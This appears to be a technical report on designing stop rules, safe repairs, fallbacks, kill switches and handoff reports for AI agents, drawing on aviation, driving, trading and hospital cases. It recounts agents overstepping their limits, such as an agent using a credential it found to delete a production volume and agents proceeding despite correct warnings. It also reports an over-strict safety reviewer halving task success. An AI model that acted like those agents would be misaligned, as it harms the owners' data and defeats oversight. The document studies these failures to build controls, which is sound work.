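The experiments also show that too much caution can stop an agent from completing its task. In Zhuang and colleagues' test, the safety reviewer cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 62% to 34%. The reviewer treated its own errors and unreadable answers as reasons to block, so part of this drop may come from a poor reviewer. With GPT-5.4 mini, the reviewer made little difference.

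Ma and colleagues measured more directly how blocking affects task completion, using a gate that let a sensitive action through only if every required protection was in place. Agents lost protection in 97 runs without the gate and in none of the 576 scheduled runs with it. A correctly built gate should achieve this, so the effect on finished tasks is more informative. When the protective service failed and the gate only refused the action, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks. When the gate also reported which protection was missing and how to obtain it legitimately, the model finished 21 of 33, though the improvement may partly be chance. With the same change, DeepSeek Flash went from finishing 28 of 36 tasks to 35 of 35.

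The agents had the same recovery tools in both versions, so the difference in results came from the guidance. A good stop rule should therefore specify which repairs the agent may still attempt.

### Which repairs an agent may try alone

The evidence supports letting an agent attempt a repair without asking permission, provided that the repair stays within the scope the agent's owner granted for the task, keeps the original safety checks, and is either repeatable or reversible. If a repair doesn't meet all of these conditions, the agent should stop and ask.

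*Scope* must mean what the owner intended, because a credential may permit much more. Railway's system accepted the PocketOS token, but Crane had created it for web domains and had never given it to the agent for work in staging. A simple version of this condition limits an agent to the credentials its harness supplied for the task. The permission must also still be valid when the repair runs. In 112 scripted cases, Ma and colleagues changed or withdrew an agent's authorization after the agent had planned a recovery. A gate that relied on the earlier approval allowed every outdated action, while one that checked again just before each action blocked them all.

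An agent repairing its own error must still apply the original checks, but it may use different tools to do so. If the usual scanner is down, for example, the agent may scan a file with another one, but it may not upload the file unscanned.

A repair is *repeatable* if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, such as resending a refund request with a valid idempotency key. The refund may be hard to reverse, but resending the request does nothing beyond what the owner has already approved.

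A repair counts as *reversible* for this purpose only if someone has tested undoing it through the same route the agent will use. At Railway, a volume deletion could be undone if it was made through the dashboard, but not through the older route. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

| What went wrong | The agent may try | The agent should stop before |
|---|---|---|
| A refund request received no answer | Looking up the refund, or resending the same request with its valid key | Creating a new refund request |
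| Its credentials do not work | Checking its own settings and trying once more | Using a token it found elsewhere |
| A required scanner is down | Waiting, or using another approved scanner | Uploading the file unscanned |
| A script overwrote files in its workspace | Restoring them from a snapshot | Recreating them and treating them as the originals |
| A storage volume seems to be causing the fault | Reading its settings and logs | Deleting the volume |

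An agent can't be trusted to decide whether its repair qualifies. The PocketOS agent probably misjudged which environment it was changing, and Lemkin's agent was wrong about whether he could recover his data. The harness should classify each tool in advance and block what the rule forbids. The platform can add a second barrier. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that tools are more to blame than agents for such deletions. His company, Prisma, makes database software that blocks the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents. Madden is promoting his company's product, but the PocketOS case supports his argument, because delaying the deletion would have made the agent's mistake easy to undo.

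The harness should also limit the number of repair attempts, much as Erlang's supervisors limit restarts. The right limit is uncertain. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results are a reason to keep it low, but the rescued runs in the AgentRewind study suggest that an agent could be allowed many more attempts if it works only on files it can restore.

When the agent reaches the limit, it should stop before starting another repair, because an unfinished repair adds its own partial changes to those left by the task. The PocketOS agent could easily have stopped. By Crane's account, it had only encountered a credential mismatch in a test environment, and messaging a developer would probably have taken a few minutes.

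## When must an agent's service keep running instead of stopping?

An agent's service must keep running when interrupting it would cause harm before anyone could step in. Aircraft flight control is the classic example, because an aircraft in flight can't stop safely as a car can on the road shoulder. A software agent that writes code can usually stop for a weekend without causing harm, while one that regulates a data centre's cooling may be able to stop for only minutes.

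### Four ways to fail

Engineers have several terms for how a system behaves after a fault, but they don't use them consistently. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving often leave the terms undefined, as do most automotive safety standards. The usual meanings are roughly these:

- **Fail-safe.** The system goes to a safe state. Designers build a railway signal so that most faults turn it red, and the trains stop.
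- **Fail-silent.** A component gives either a correct output or none. In a BMW driving system that *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines, the drive unit can safely fail this way, presumably because a car without engine power can still steer and brake.
- **Fail-degraded.** The system keeps going with reduced abilities. A car in "limp-home" mode limits its engine power but can still reach a garage.
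- **Fail-operational.** The service continues despite the fault, as an aircraft's flight controls must.

A component can safely go silent only if nothing depends on it. A refund agent that crashes may be fail-silent and still leave a customer's record locked.

The right term also depends on which part of a system it describes. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, Airbus airliners from the A320 to the A380 have three sets of flight control rules, called normal, alternate and direct law, plus a mechanical backup. With each step down, the computers' automatic protection degrades, but the aircraft remains under control.

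The less a driving system can rely on a human, the more it must keep working after a failure. At level 2 the driver is already supervising, so a system that switches off and makes this clear to them may be safe enough. A level 3 system has to keep driving until the user takes over, and a level 4 system can't count on a user to do so. According to Schorn (2021), certain systems must therefore keep working after a single failure for long enough to hand over to a driver or bring the vehicle to a safe state.

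The BMW system meets this requirement with two channels, each able to drive the car. One drives while the other is on standby, and after a failure the car continues in one of three fallback modes and prompts the driver to take over. Even a level 4 car needs to keep operating after a failure only until it has stopped, perhaps a minute later, whereas an aircraft needs to keep operating until it lands.

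### A test for agents

Two times determine what an agent needs. The *grace period* is how long the service can be absent before the harm exceeds what its owner will accept. The *substitution time* is how long it takes before a competent person or program is doing the work. An on-call engineer who answers after 5 minutes but needs another 40 to understand the problem has a substitution time of 45 minutes. The formula for choosing a stop uses similar quantities, the loss per hour and the wait.

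If the substitution time is shorter than the grace period, the agent can stop, provided it leaves its work in a safe stopping state. If it is longer, some service has to continue until the substitute arrives. Reduced service is enough if it keeps the harm acceptable during that time. Otherwise, the full service has to continue. The times below are invented but plausible.

| Agent | Grace period | Substitution time | What it needs |
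|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent working on a separate branch | Days | Until the next working morning | Fail-safe: stop and keep the branch |
| Customer-service agent for an online shop | 2 hours, as the queue grows | 4 hours, to call in extra staff | Fail-degraded: answer simple questions and take messages |
| Agent managing a cloud outage | 2 minutes | 15 minutes, for an on-call engineer | Fail-degraded: run approved steps, such as diverting traffic, and attempt nothing new |
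| Agent controlling a data centre's cooling | 10 minutes | 40 minutes, for a technician | Fail-operational: a thermostat takes over at once |

A company should apply the test to each function separately. If a bank's customer-service agent also blocks stolen cards, that function has almost no grace period, but questions about opening hours can wait until Monday. The result also changes during a task. The coding agent may lose its grace period, which was originally days long, once it starts installing a new version on a live website.

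### A simple controller behind a clever one

In a 2001 article, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed the *Simplex architecture* as a way to keep a service running when nobody can fully verify its best component. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, well-tested one that can take over. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the architecture as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

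Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot verify a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

1. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, change or delete items.
2. A timer starts, based on the fast program's promised speed.
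3. If the fast program finishes in time, a check runs through the list once to confirm that it is in order.
4. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list.

The output is always correct, even if the "fast program" is a person. The method is useful because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it.

Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell in advance whether a command is correct. In those cases, Simplex checks only whether the system would still be stable after the command, and rejects any command that might make it unstable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose complex normal controller is backed up by a simpler secondary one based on control laws developed for the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

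For the cooling agent, suppose the air reaching the servers must stay below 32°C. If the agent fails, the temperature may rise by 1°C a minute, and the thermostat takes three minutes to halt the rise. The thermostat therefore has to take over before the air reaches 29°C. At 31°C nothing has overheated yet, but it is too late to switch. The monitor doesn't have to determine whether the agent is faulty, which is a big advantage because faults are hard to detect.

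For this to work, Sha writes, the unverified component must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the software that switches between them, and the simple controller must run on time and keep working despite the expected faults. An agent whose administrator token lets it change the thermostat's settings would break the first condition.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes applying Simplex to language-model agents as an open problem, because these agents' failures come more from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols than from broken hardware or explicit logic errors. A customer conversation also has no quantity like temperature that can be measured directly. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate that examines an agent's changes to cloud infrastructure before they run, but acknowledges that judging what a change means remains probabilistic.

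Software agents can still use a rougher version of Sha's check, asking whether the fallback could keep the service running after the agent's next action. Deleting a volume that holds live records would fail this check.

Simplex also seems to let a company replace the model without repeating the safety argument, since the argument covers only the gate and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which a common method of certifying such systems violates. A company that changes its model should therefore at least test the fallback again.

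### Reduced service, standbys and people

When a service has no simple backup, such as a thermostat, the harness can remove some of the agent's permissions and leave it with the work it still does well. For example, a shop's agent that has started to misjudge refunds could lose access to payments but continue to track parcels. This works best when the fault affects only one function. If the agent misunderstands customers in general, removing permissions limits the damage but doesn't improve its answers.

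A *standby agent* is a second agent that is already running or ready to start. It needs the state of the unfinished tasks, and protection such as fencing tokens to prevent conflicting actions if the first agent is only slow. But copying the state also copies any errors in it. If the first agent wrongly recorded a refund as failed, the standby may pay the customer again.

The remaining option is to fall back on fixed rules or human operators, such as a telephone menu or a call centre. Fixed rules fail in ways that are easier to understand, but they cover fewer cases than people do when there are enough staff. Waymo's queue for remote assistance shows why plans should allow for several failures at once.

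### How much does a second agent help?

Suppose each of two agents is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down for 1% of 1% of the time, which is 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year. If they share some failures, the result is much worse:

*both unavailable = s × q + ((1 − s) × q)²*

Here *q* is the share of time each agent is unavailable, and *s* is the fraction of that time due to shared causes. If *q* is 1% and *s* is 10%, shared causes make both agents unavailable 0.1% of the time, while separate failures coincide only 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, nearly eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent.

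| Arrangement | Time with no agent available | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two agents, no shared failures | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two agents, 10% of failures shared | 0.108% | 9.5 hours |
| Three agents, 10% of failures shared by all | 0.100% | 8.8 hours |
| Two agents, 1% of failures shared | 0.020% | 1.7 hours |

Adding a third agent with the same weakness cuts downtime by only about 40 minutes a year, while reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% cuts it by almost eight hours. The table also leaves out switching delays and failures. If the switch fails one time in 20, that adds more than four hours of downtime a year.

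Two agents that use the same model provider can easily fail together. Anthropic's *Elevated rate of errors for multiple models* (2026) reports an incident of about two hours on 12 January 2026, and its *Elevated errors across multiple models* (2026) reports one of about 80 minutes on 6 May. A third, on 23 November, lasted 78 minutes according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), and the official updates named five Claude models, from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2, along with "other Claude models". A standby that used a different Claude model through the same service could have failed at the same time. Not every request failed during these incidents, so their durations are not pure downtime.

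A cloud provider can also be a shared cause of failure. An outage in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The cause was a timing bug (a race condition) in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, an AWS database. InfoQ (2025) reports that the failure also affected launches of new virtual servers and other services that rely on DynamoDB. A company that planned to start a standby agent only when needed might therefore have been unable to start it.

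Manual fallback had a similar weakness. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, wrote that companies' written failover procedures assumed access to AWS controls that were also unavailable. Anyone can check their own procedures for the same assumption.

Redundancy also doesn't help when an agent is available but wrong. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of agents for engineering and operations, cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where the main concern is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, however, Foo summarises Sha's 2001 article as arguing that dividing development effort among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, and that a simple, reliable core matters more. For agents, the two ideas often lead to the same choice. A thermostat,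 for example, is both simpler than a language model and very different from one.

### What AWS advises

The Agentic AI Lens is AWS's guide to agents. AWS recommends several of its own products in it and reports no tests of the methods.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends an automatic cutoff for every outside service an agent depends on. The cutoff might, for example, stop calls to a service if half of them fail within 60 seconds, then try again every 30 seconds. If a tool fails, the agent should switch to an equivalent tool, then to reduced service, and finally to a person. A team of agents can fall back to a single agent with reduced abilities. AWS also recommends telling users when quality drops and rehearsing failures every quarter.

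A companion page, AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures*, distinguishes temporary errors, which are worth retrying, from permanent ones such as a refused permission. It recommends limiting retries, then using a fallback or human review. Under this rule, the PocketOS agent should not have kept trying to get past its credential mismatch.

AWS's guidance is mostly sensible, but two of its examples have the weakness shown by the arithmetic. If a model fails, AWS suggests switching from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3 Haiku, both older Anthropic models. Customers who reach Claude through AWS may escape an outage of Anthropic's own service, but both models would then depend on AWS. The guidance also suggests storing the shared retry count in DynamoDB. During the October 2025 outage, a cutoff that kept its count in the affected region might not have been able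 to read it.

### Keeping the service without the agent

A serious objection to making agents fail-operational is that companies afraid of downtime may leave a faulty agent running, and each further action can add to the harm. This has happened at trading firms that failed to halt faulty programs. An agent handling an outage may misread the situation and restart healthy servers, and a standby with the same model and information may keep restarting them.

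A service that must keep running can do so without its agent. Suppose a shop loses $200 an hour when it has no customer service. Its faulty agent talks to 100 customers an hour and wrongly grants 5 of them a $100 refund, which costs $500 an hour. With a telephone menu and a callback list instead, the shop would lose $80 an hour because some customers would be frustrated. Stopping the service is better than keeping the faulty agent, and the menu is better than either. Even if the agent made only one such mistake an hour, the menu would cost $20 an hour less.

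The reply depends on having a substitute ready. Without the menu, the shop would have to choose between a faulty agent and no service, and at one mistake an hour it would have a financial reason to keep the faulty agent. A company can also lose its substitute gradually, for example by dismissing its support staff after the agent has worked well for a year. Its substitution time may then grow from hours to the weeks it takes to hire and train new people, so that the agent can no longer stop safely.

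## What do trading kill switches show about stopping automated agents?

Securities firms have had more practice than most at stopping faulty software, because their trading programs send orders faster than staff can check them. US and EU rules require firms to limit what these programs can send. EU rules also require a *kill switch*, a control that cancels a firm's unfilled orders. A kill switch can't undo completed trades. In two large accidents, firms that had many controls still sent huge numbers of unwanted orders to the market.

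### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, spent 45 minutes making trades its customers had not asked for and lost more than $460 million. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the trades came from code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

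Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature, Power Peg, did the same and stopped once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the share-counting function to another part of the program. It left Power Peg on its servers without retesting it, so nobody noticed that the feature would no longer stop when an order was filled.

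In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight SMARS servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

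After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for customers whose requests Knight had already filled. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it.

Staff then tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, so Power Peg began handling incoming orders there too. Removing the latest change, a common first response to a fault, helps only if the earlier version was safe. Knight's staff acted on a wrong diagnosis, like the agents that made things worse by trying to repair their own errors.

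By the time Knight stopped sending orders, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, or nearly $150 million for each minute it stayed connected. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. One of Knight's trading groups already had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies if they lost too much money, but SMARS had no similar control.

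A US rule requiring controls on market access had applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### The layers of control

*Pre-trade limits* check an order before it reaches the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) sets out the US requirement, Rule 15c3-5. A broker must have controls designed to block orders that exceed its credit or capital limits or look erroneous or duplicated. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer trading through the broker can't raise its own limit.

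Brokers don't always keep that control. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes firms that relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, or let a trading venue set their limits.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) adds an *execution throttle*, which counts how often a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the throttle disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on. A throttle on SMARS might have stopped Power Peg early, because the fault was the same action repeated.

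Article 12 of the same regulation requires *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel immediately any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify the program and the trader or client behind each order, since otherwise it could not cancel only a faulty program's orders. Cancelling orders doesn't stop the program from sending new ones, so the regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting it down.

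A firm whose systems have failed may be unable to use its kill switch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* therefore requires trading venues to have one too. A venue can cancel a member's orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the market operator or a regulator has suspended trading.

With *cancel-on-disconnect*, the exchange monitors its connection to each trader and cancels waiting orders without a request if the connection fails. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* explains that this prevents orders from being stuck in an unknown state, and recommends a heartbeat every five seconds if the trader's connection is fast and reliable enough.

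Some orders are better left in place when a trader's connection drops. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* exempts orders that a trader has marked to stay open until a certain date or until cancelled. In *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect*, a discussion among developers of FIX, the standard message format for trading, Prewett argues for also keeping stop-loss orders, which sell a holding automatically if its price falls to a set level. If the exchange cancelled such an order, the trader would lose this protection while unable to respond to a falling price. He therefore wants traders to be able to choose whether a disconnect cancels each order. A developer could similarly choose in advance whether a stopped agent's message should be held or sent.

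In a *market-wide halt*, exchanges pause trading for everyone, usually because a major share index has fallen by a set percentage. The pause gives traders time to think, but it also prevents them from selling what they hold.

| Control | Who or what triggers it | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's software | New orders above the limit | Orders below the limit, however many, unless another limit covers the total |
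| Execution throttle | The firm's software; only designated staff can lift it | A strategy that has run too many times | Trades from the earlier runs |
| Firm's kill switch | Authorised staff at the firm | Waiting orders on any or all venues | Completed trades, and a program that may still be running |
| Venue's kill switch | The venue, sometimes at the firm's or a regulator's request | Waiting orders on that venue | Completed trades, and orders on other venues |
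| Cancel-on-disconnect | The exchange's software, when a connection fails | Most waiting orders sent through that connection | Completed trades and exempt orders |
| Market-wide halt | The exchanges, usually under an automatic rule | Trading by everyone | Everyone's holdings, which they cannot sell until trading resumes |

Cancel-on-disconnect would not have helped Knight, because its connection to the exchanges was working. A limit or a person has to catch a faulty program that stays connected.

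### What cancelling leaves behind

Every control in the table leaves completed trades in place. In an invented example, a program should buy 1,000 shares at $50 each but orders 100,000. The exchange has filled 60,000 of them when staff use the kill switch, which cancels the other 40,000. The firm now owns 59,000 shares too many, worth $2.95 million, and has several ways to deal with them:

- **Keep them.** Each 1% fall in the price costs the firm $29,500, and each 1% rise earns it the same amount.
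- **Sell them at once.** A large, sudden sale pushes the price down. If the firm gets $49.60 a share on average, it loses $23,600.
- **Sell them over the day.** If the slower sale lowers the average price by only 10 cents, that costs $5,900, but the price may also fall for other reasons before the firm has finished.
- **Hedge them.** The firm makes an offsetting trade, such as selling futures on a share index. Suppose the shares then fall by 3% and the index by 2%. The firm loses $88,500 on the shares and gains $59,000 on the futures, so it is still $29,500 worse off.

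Pressing the switch was right, because it stopped the program from buying another 40,000 shares. But the firm still had a loss or a risk to manage, and every option except keeping the shares required new orders. A switch that blocked all new orders would therefore also prevent the firm from correcting its position, just as read-only access prevents an agent from releasing a lock.

EU regulation requires a firm to be able to shut down its trading programs without creating disorderly markets, and to have a plan for managing the orders and positions they leave. If the firm's limits block an order it still wants to send, staff can temporarily override them for that trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it.

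Knight was left with the same problem on a much larger scale. It owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. In another 74 it had *short positions* of about $3.15 billion: it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. The two sides nearly balanced, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had little overall effect. But Knight's own trades had moved the prices of individual stocks against it. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Knight probably bought many shares at prices it had pushed up and sold others at prices it had pushed down. It eventually lost about 7% of the combined value of its positions.

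### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the firm, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader checked the basket's value on the screen, but a price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Most were *soft blocks*, which a trader could override, and the trader overrode them all with one click. *Hard blocks*, which no trader could override, stopped only the largest individual orders.

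| What happened to the basket | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The next system rejected, because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| A trading algorithm received | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended after selling had begun | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

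The controls blocked or suspended about 94% of the basket, yet the firm still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. The sale would probably have been much larger if the algorithm had not been spreading the orders over the day. Most of the orders that got past the controls were still unsold when the trader cancelled about 14 minutes later. The firm lost $48 million, and the sale coincided with a drop of just over 4% in an index of European shares.

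The main missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The London desk had only a soft block, and its warning gave no value for the basket because of the missing price data. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

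Two teams were supposed to monitor trading independently of the trader, but neither stopped the sale. One team, which was covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Instead, it called trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

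The trader noticed first, at 9:07, when a risk report showed a large and growing short position. Finding and cancelling the order took several attempts and lasted until 9:10:30. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing its systems individually but not testing how an order passed through all of them. The two regulators fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

The two cases are regulators' accounts of failures, so they are evidence of how the controls fail. They can't show how often the controls work, because nobody publishes a count of the errors that trading limits block every day.

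### What agents can borrow

Limits outside the trading program are probably the easiest part to copy. A company can put a refund limit in its payment gateway, where the agent can't change it. As in the Citigroup case, a limit on each item is not enough. If the gateway allows refunds of up to $500, a malfunctioning agent could send 1,000 refunds of $480, totalling $480,000. A daily limit of $5,000 in total would stop it after ten refunds.

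These should be hard limits, because traders and agents can ignore warnings. Citigroup's trader clicked past hundreds of them, and some of the agents that Ma and colleagues tested also went ahead despite correct warnings. An execution throttle would also suit agents. For example, the gateway could block an agent after its second refund to the same customer until a member of staff reviewed the account.

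Someone other than the agent and its immediate operator should be able to stop it. The EU regulation requires both the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading, and the monitoring system must produce alerts within five seconds. But independent monitoring did little at Citigroup, because one team overlooked its alerts and the other team's software had hidden most of them. A company that runs agents also needs to write down in advance which signs justify disconnecting one, so that staff don't try to diagnose the fault while the agent is still sending payments.

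Finally, a stop needs testing under load. The EU regulation requires firms to test their controls every year with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. An equivalent test for refund agents would stop a few hundred of them mid-task. The testers would then check the payment provider, the mail system and the accounts for any actions that still went through.

### Where the comparison breaks down

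Kill switches are unusually easy to build for trading because orders have a standard format, and each waiting order sits at one venue, which accepts a standard message to cancel it. Outside trading, an agent may leave behind a refund request, a scheduled email and a rented server. Each needs a different command to cancel it, and some services may not offer one.

Traders can also find out what a stop did. After a trader reconnects, Cboe provides a report on each order it cancelled. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a *canceled* status does not show whether the money moved. To produce the equivalent of Cboe's reports, a harness would have to query every service the agent had used.

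The problems left after a stop are also usually easier to deal with in trading than with software agents. Unwanted shares have a market price, so the firm can normally sell them, though perhaps at a heavy loss. If an agent has sent a misleading email or deleted a database, its owner can't resolve the problem through a sale.

Trading limits also rely on quantities that software can count, such as dollars, shares and messages. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a single request with no price attached, so neither a spending limit nor a throttle would have stopped it. An outside control on such actions has to depend on the type of action, as Railway's delay on deleting storage volumes does.

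## What must the person taking over be told?

Whoever takes over from a stopped agent needs to know what the agent has done, what may still happen and how soon. A handover is risky even between people, because the newcomer lacks context and often has little time. Researchers have measured this risk in cars and hospitals, and recently in agents that continue other agents' work.

### Taking over a car

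When a level 3 system asks its user to drive, the user has to look up, understand the traffic and act. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 publications on this handover. They measure *takeover time* from the request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. In an analysis of 520 cases in their review, the average was 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

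Averages are a poor basis for design because some drivers take much longer than most. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds, which some researchers consider too short. A very early request can also fail, because drivers may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose adjusting the time to the driver and the situation:

*time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer*

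In the studies compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, and the recommended times left an average buffer of 6 seconds after that. Drivers thus needed more than twice as long to deal with the situation as they did to take over.

Real cars may give drivers far less time. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. People can also misjudge who is in control. In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, a study of coloured warning displays, the automation had to intervene in most takeovers, but most participants thought they had managed by themselves.

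Office work allows more time, but slow responses cause the same problem. Suppose staff answer eight of ten alerts in 10 minutes and the other two in three hours. The average is 44 minutes, but a harness that holds a doubtful email for an hour would release it before anyone answered in two cases out of ten.

### Handing over a patient

An employee who takes over tasks from several stopped agents may be in a similar position to a doctor starting a night shift. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, the night doctor is responsible for more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision.

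I-PASS is a fixed order for handing over a patient: *illness severity*, *patient summary*, *action list*, *situation awareness and contingency plans*, and *synthesis by receiver*, in which the incoming doctor repeats back the main points. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested it in children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year.

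The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, which suggests that the programme caused the improvement. Spoken handovers took no longer than before.

The study had no control hospitals, but the nine hospitals started the programme in three waves, which makes an unrelated trend a less likely explanation. The nurses who searched for errors knew whether the programme had begun, but the doctors who classified the errors did not. The error rate didn't change significantly at three of the hospitals. Medication errors, which had made up almost half of all errors, didn't change significantly either. The programme also included workshops, observation by senior doctors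 and a publicity campaign, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the I-PASS format. A company that only copied the headings into a form might see a much smaller benefit.

Later results are mixed. Harvard Medical School describes a follow-up in 32 hospitals where adverse events fell by 47%, but this figure came from the resident doctors' own reports. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that handovers stayed better for 18 months, but that readmissions and several complications did not change significantly.

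### What a handoff report should contain

No standard specifies a handoff report for agents, but the leftovers in the refund example suggest eight entries:

1. **Goal and authority.** This is the original assignment and its limits, copied word for word.
2. **Completed effects.** Each one needs an identifier, such as an invoice number, so that the person can look it up.
3. **Unknown outcomes.** The report must keep these separate from failures, because a person who reads "refund failed" may send another.
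4. **What is still live.** This covers locks, tokens, running jobs and scheduled messages.
5. **Deadlines.** Each is a clock time at which harm begins or an option ends.
6. **Why the agent stopped.** The report should distinguish what the supervisor observed from what anyone has inferred.
7. **What the agent tried.** This saves the person from repeating a failed repair.
8. **Recommendation and confidence.** The person needs to know what to do next and how reliable that advice is.

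I-PASS starts with the severity of the illness, and a handoff report should likewise start with whatever needs attention first. It should also state who is in control, given the results of the car study with the coloured displays. The full report below, for the refund example, uses invented times and numbers. The agent's supervisor compiled it because the agent had crashed.

| Entry | Report on the correction of invoice 7315, compiled at 10:52 |
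|---|---|
| **Act first** | Hold the email to the customer before 16:00 today. The agent has stopped, and nobody is in charge of this task until you accept it. |
| **Goal and authority** | "Correct the double charge on invoice 7315. You may change this customer's invoices, refund up to $480 and email the customer." Assigned by the billing manager. The customer has paid $960 for a $480 service. |
| **Completed effects** | 10:38: cancelled invoice 7315. The accounting system confirmed this as change 88214. |
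| **Unknown outcomes** | 10:41: requested a refund of $480, with idempotency key *refund-7315-duplicate*. No answer arrived. The money may or may not be on its way. |
| **Not started** | The new invoice for $480. |
| **Still live** | A lock on the customer's record, which does not expire. An administrator token, valid until 18:30. An email scheduled for 16:00 that promises a fix by Friday. The log lists no other jobs. |
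| **Deadlines** | Now: colleagues cannot edit the record, and anyone who obtains the token can use it. 16:00: the email goes out. 23:00: the nightly job may book the customer's payment as credit. 10:41 tomorrow: resending the refund request with its key stops being safe. |
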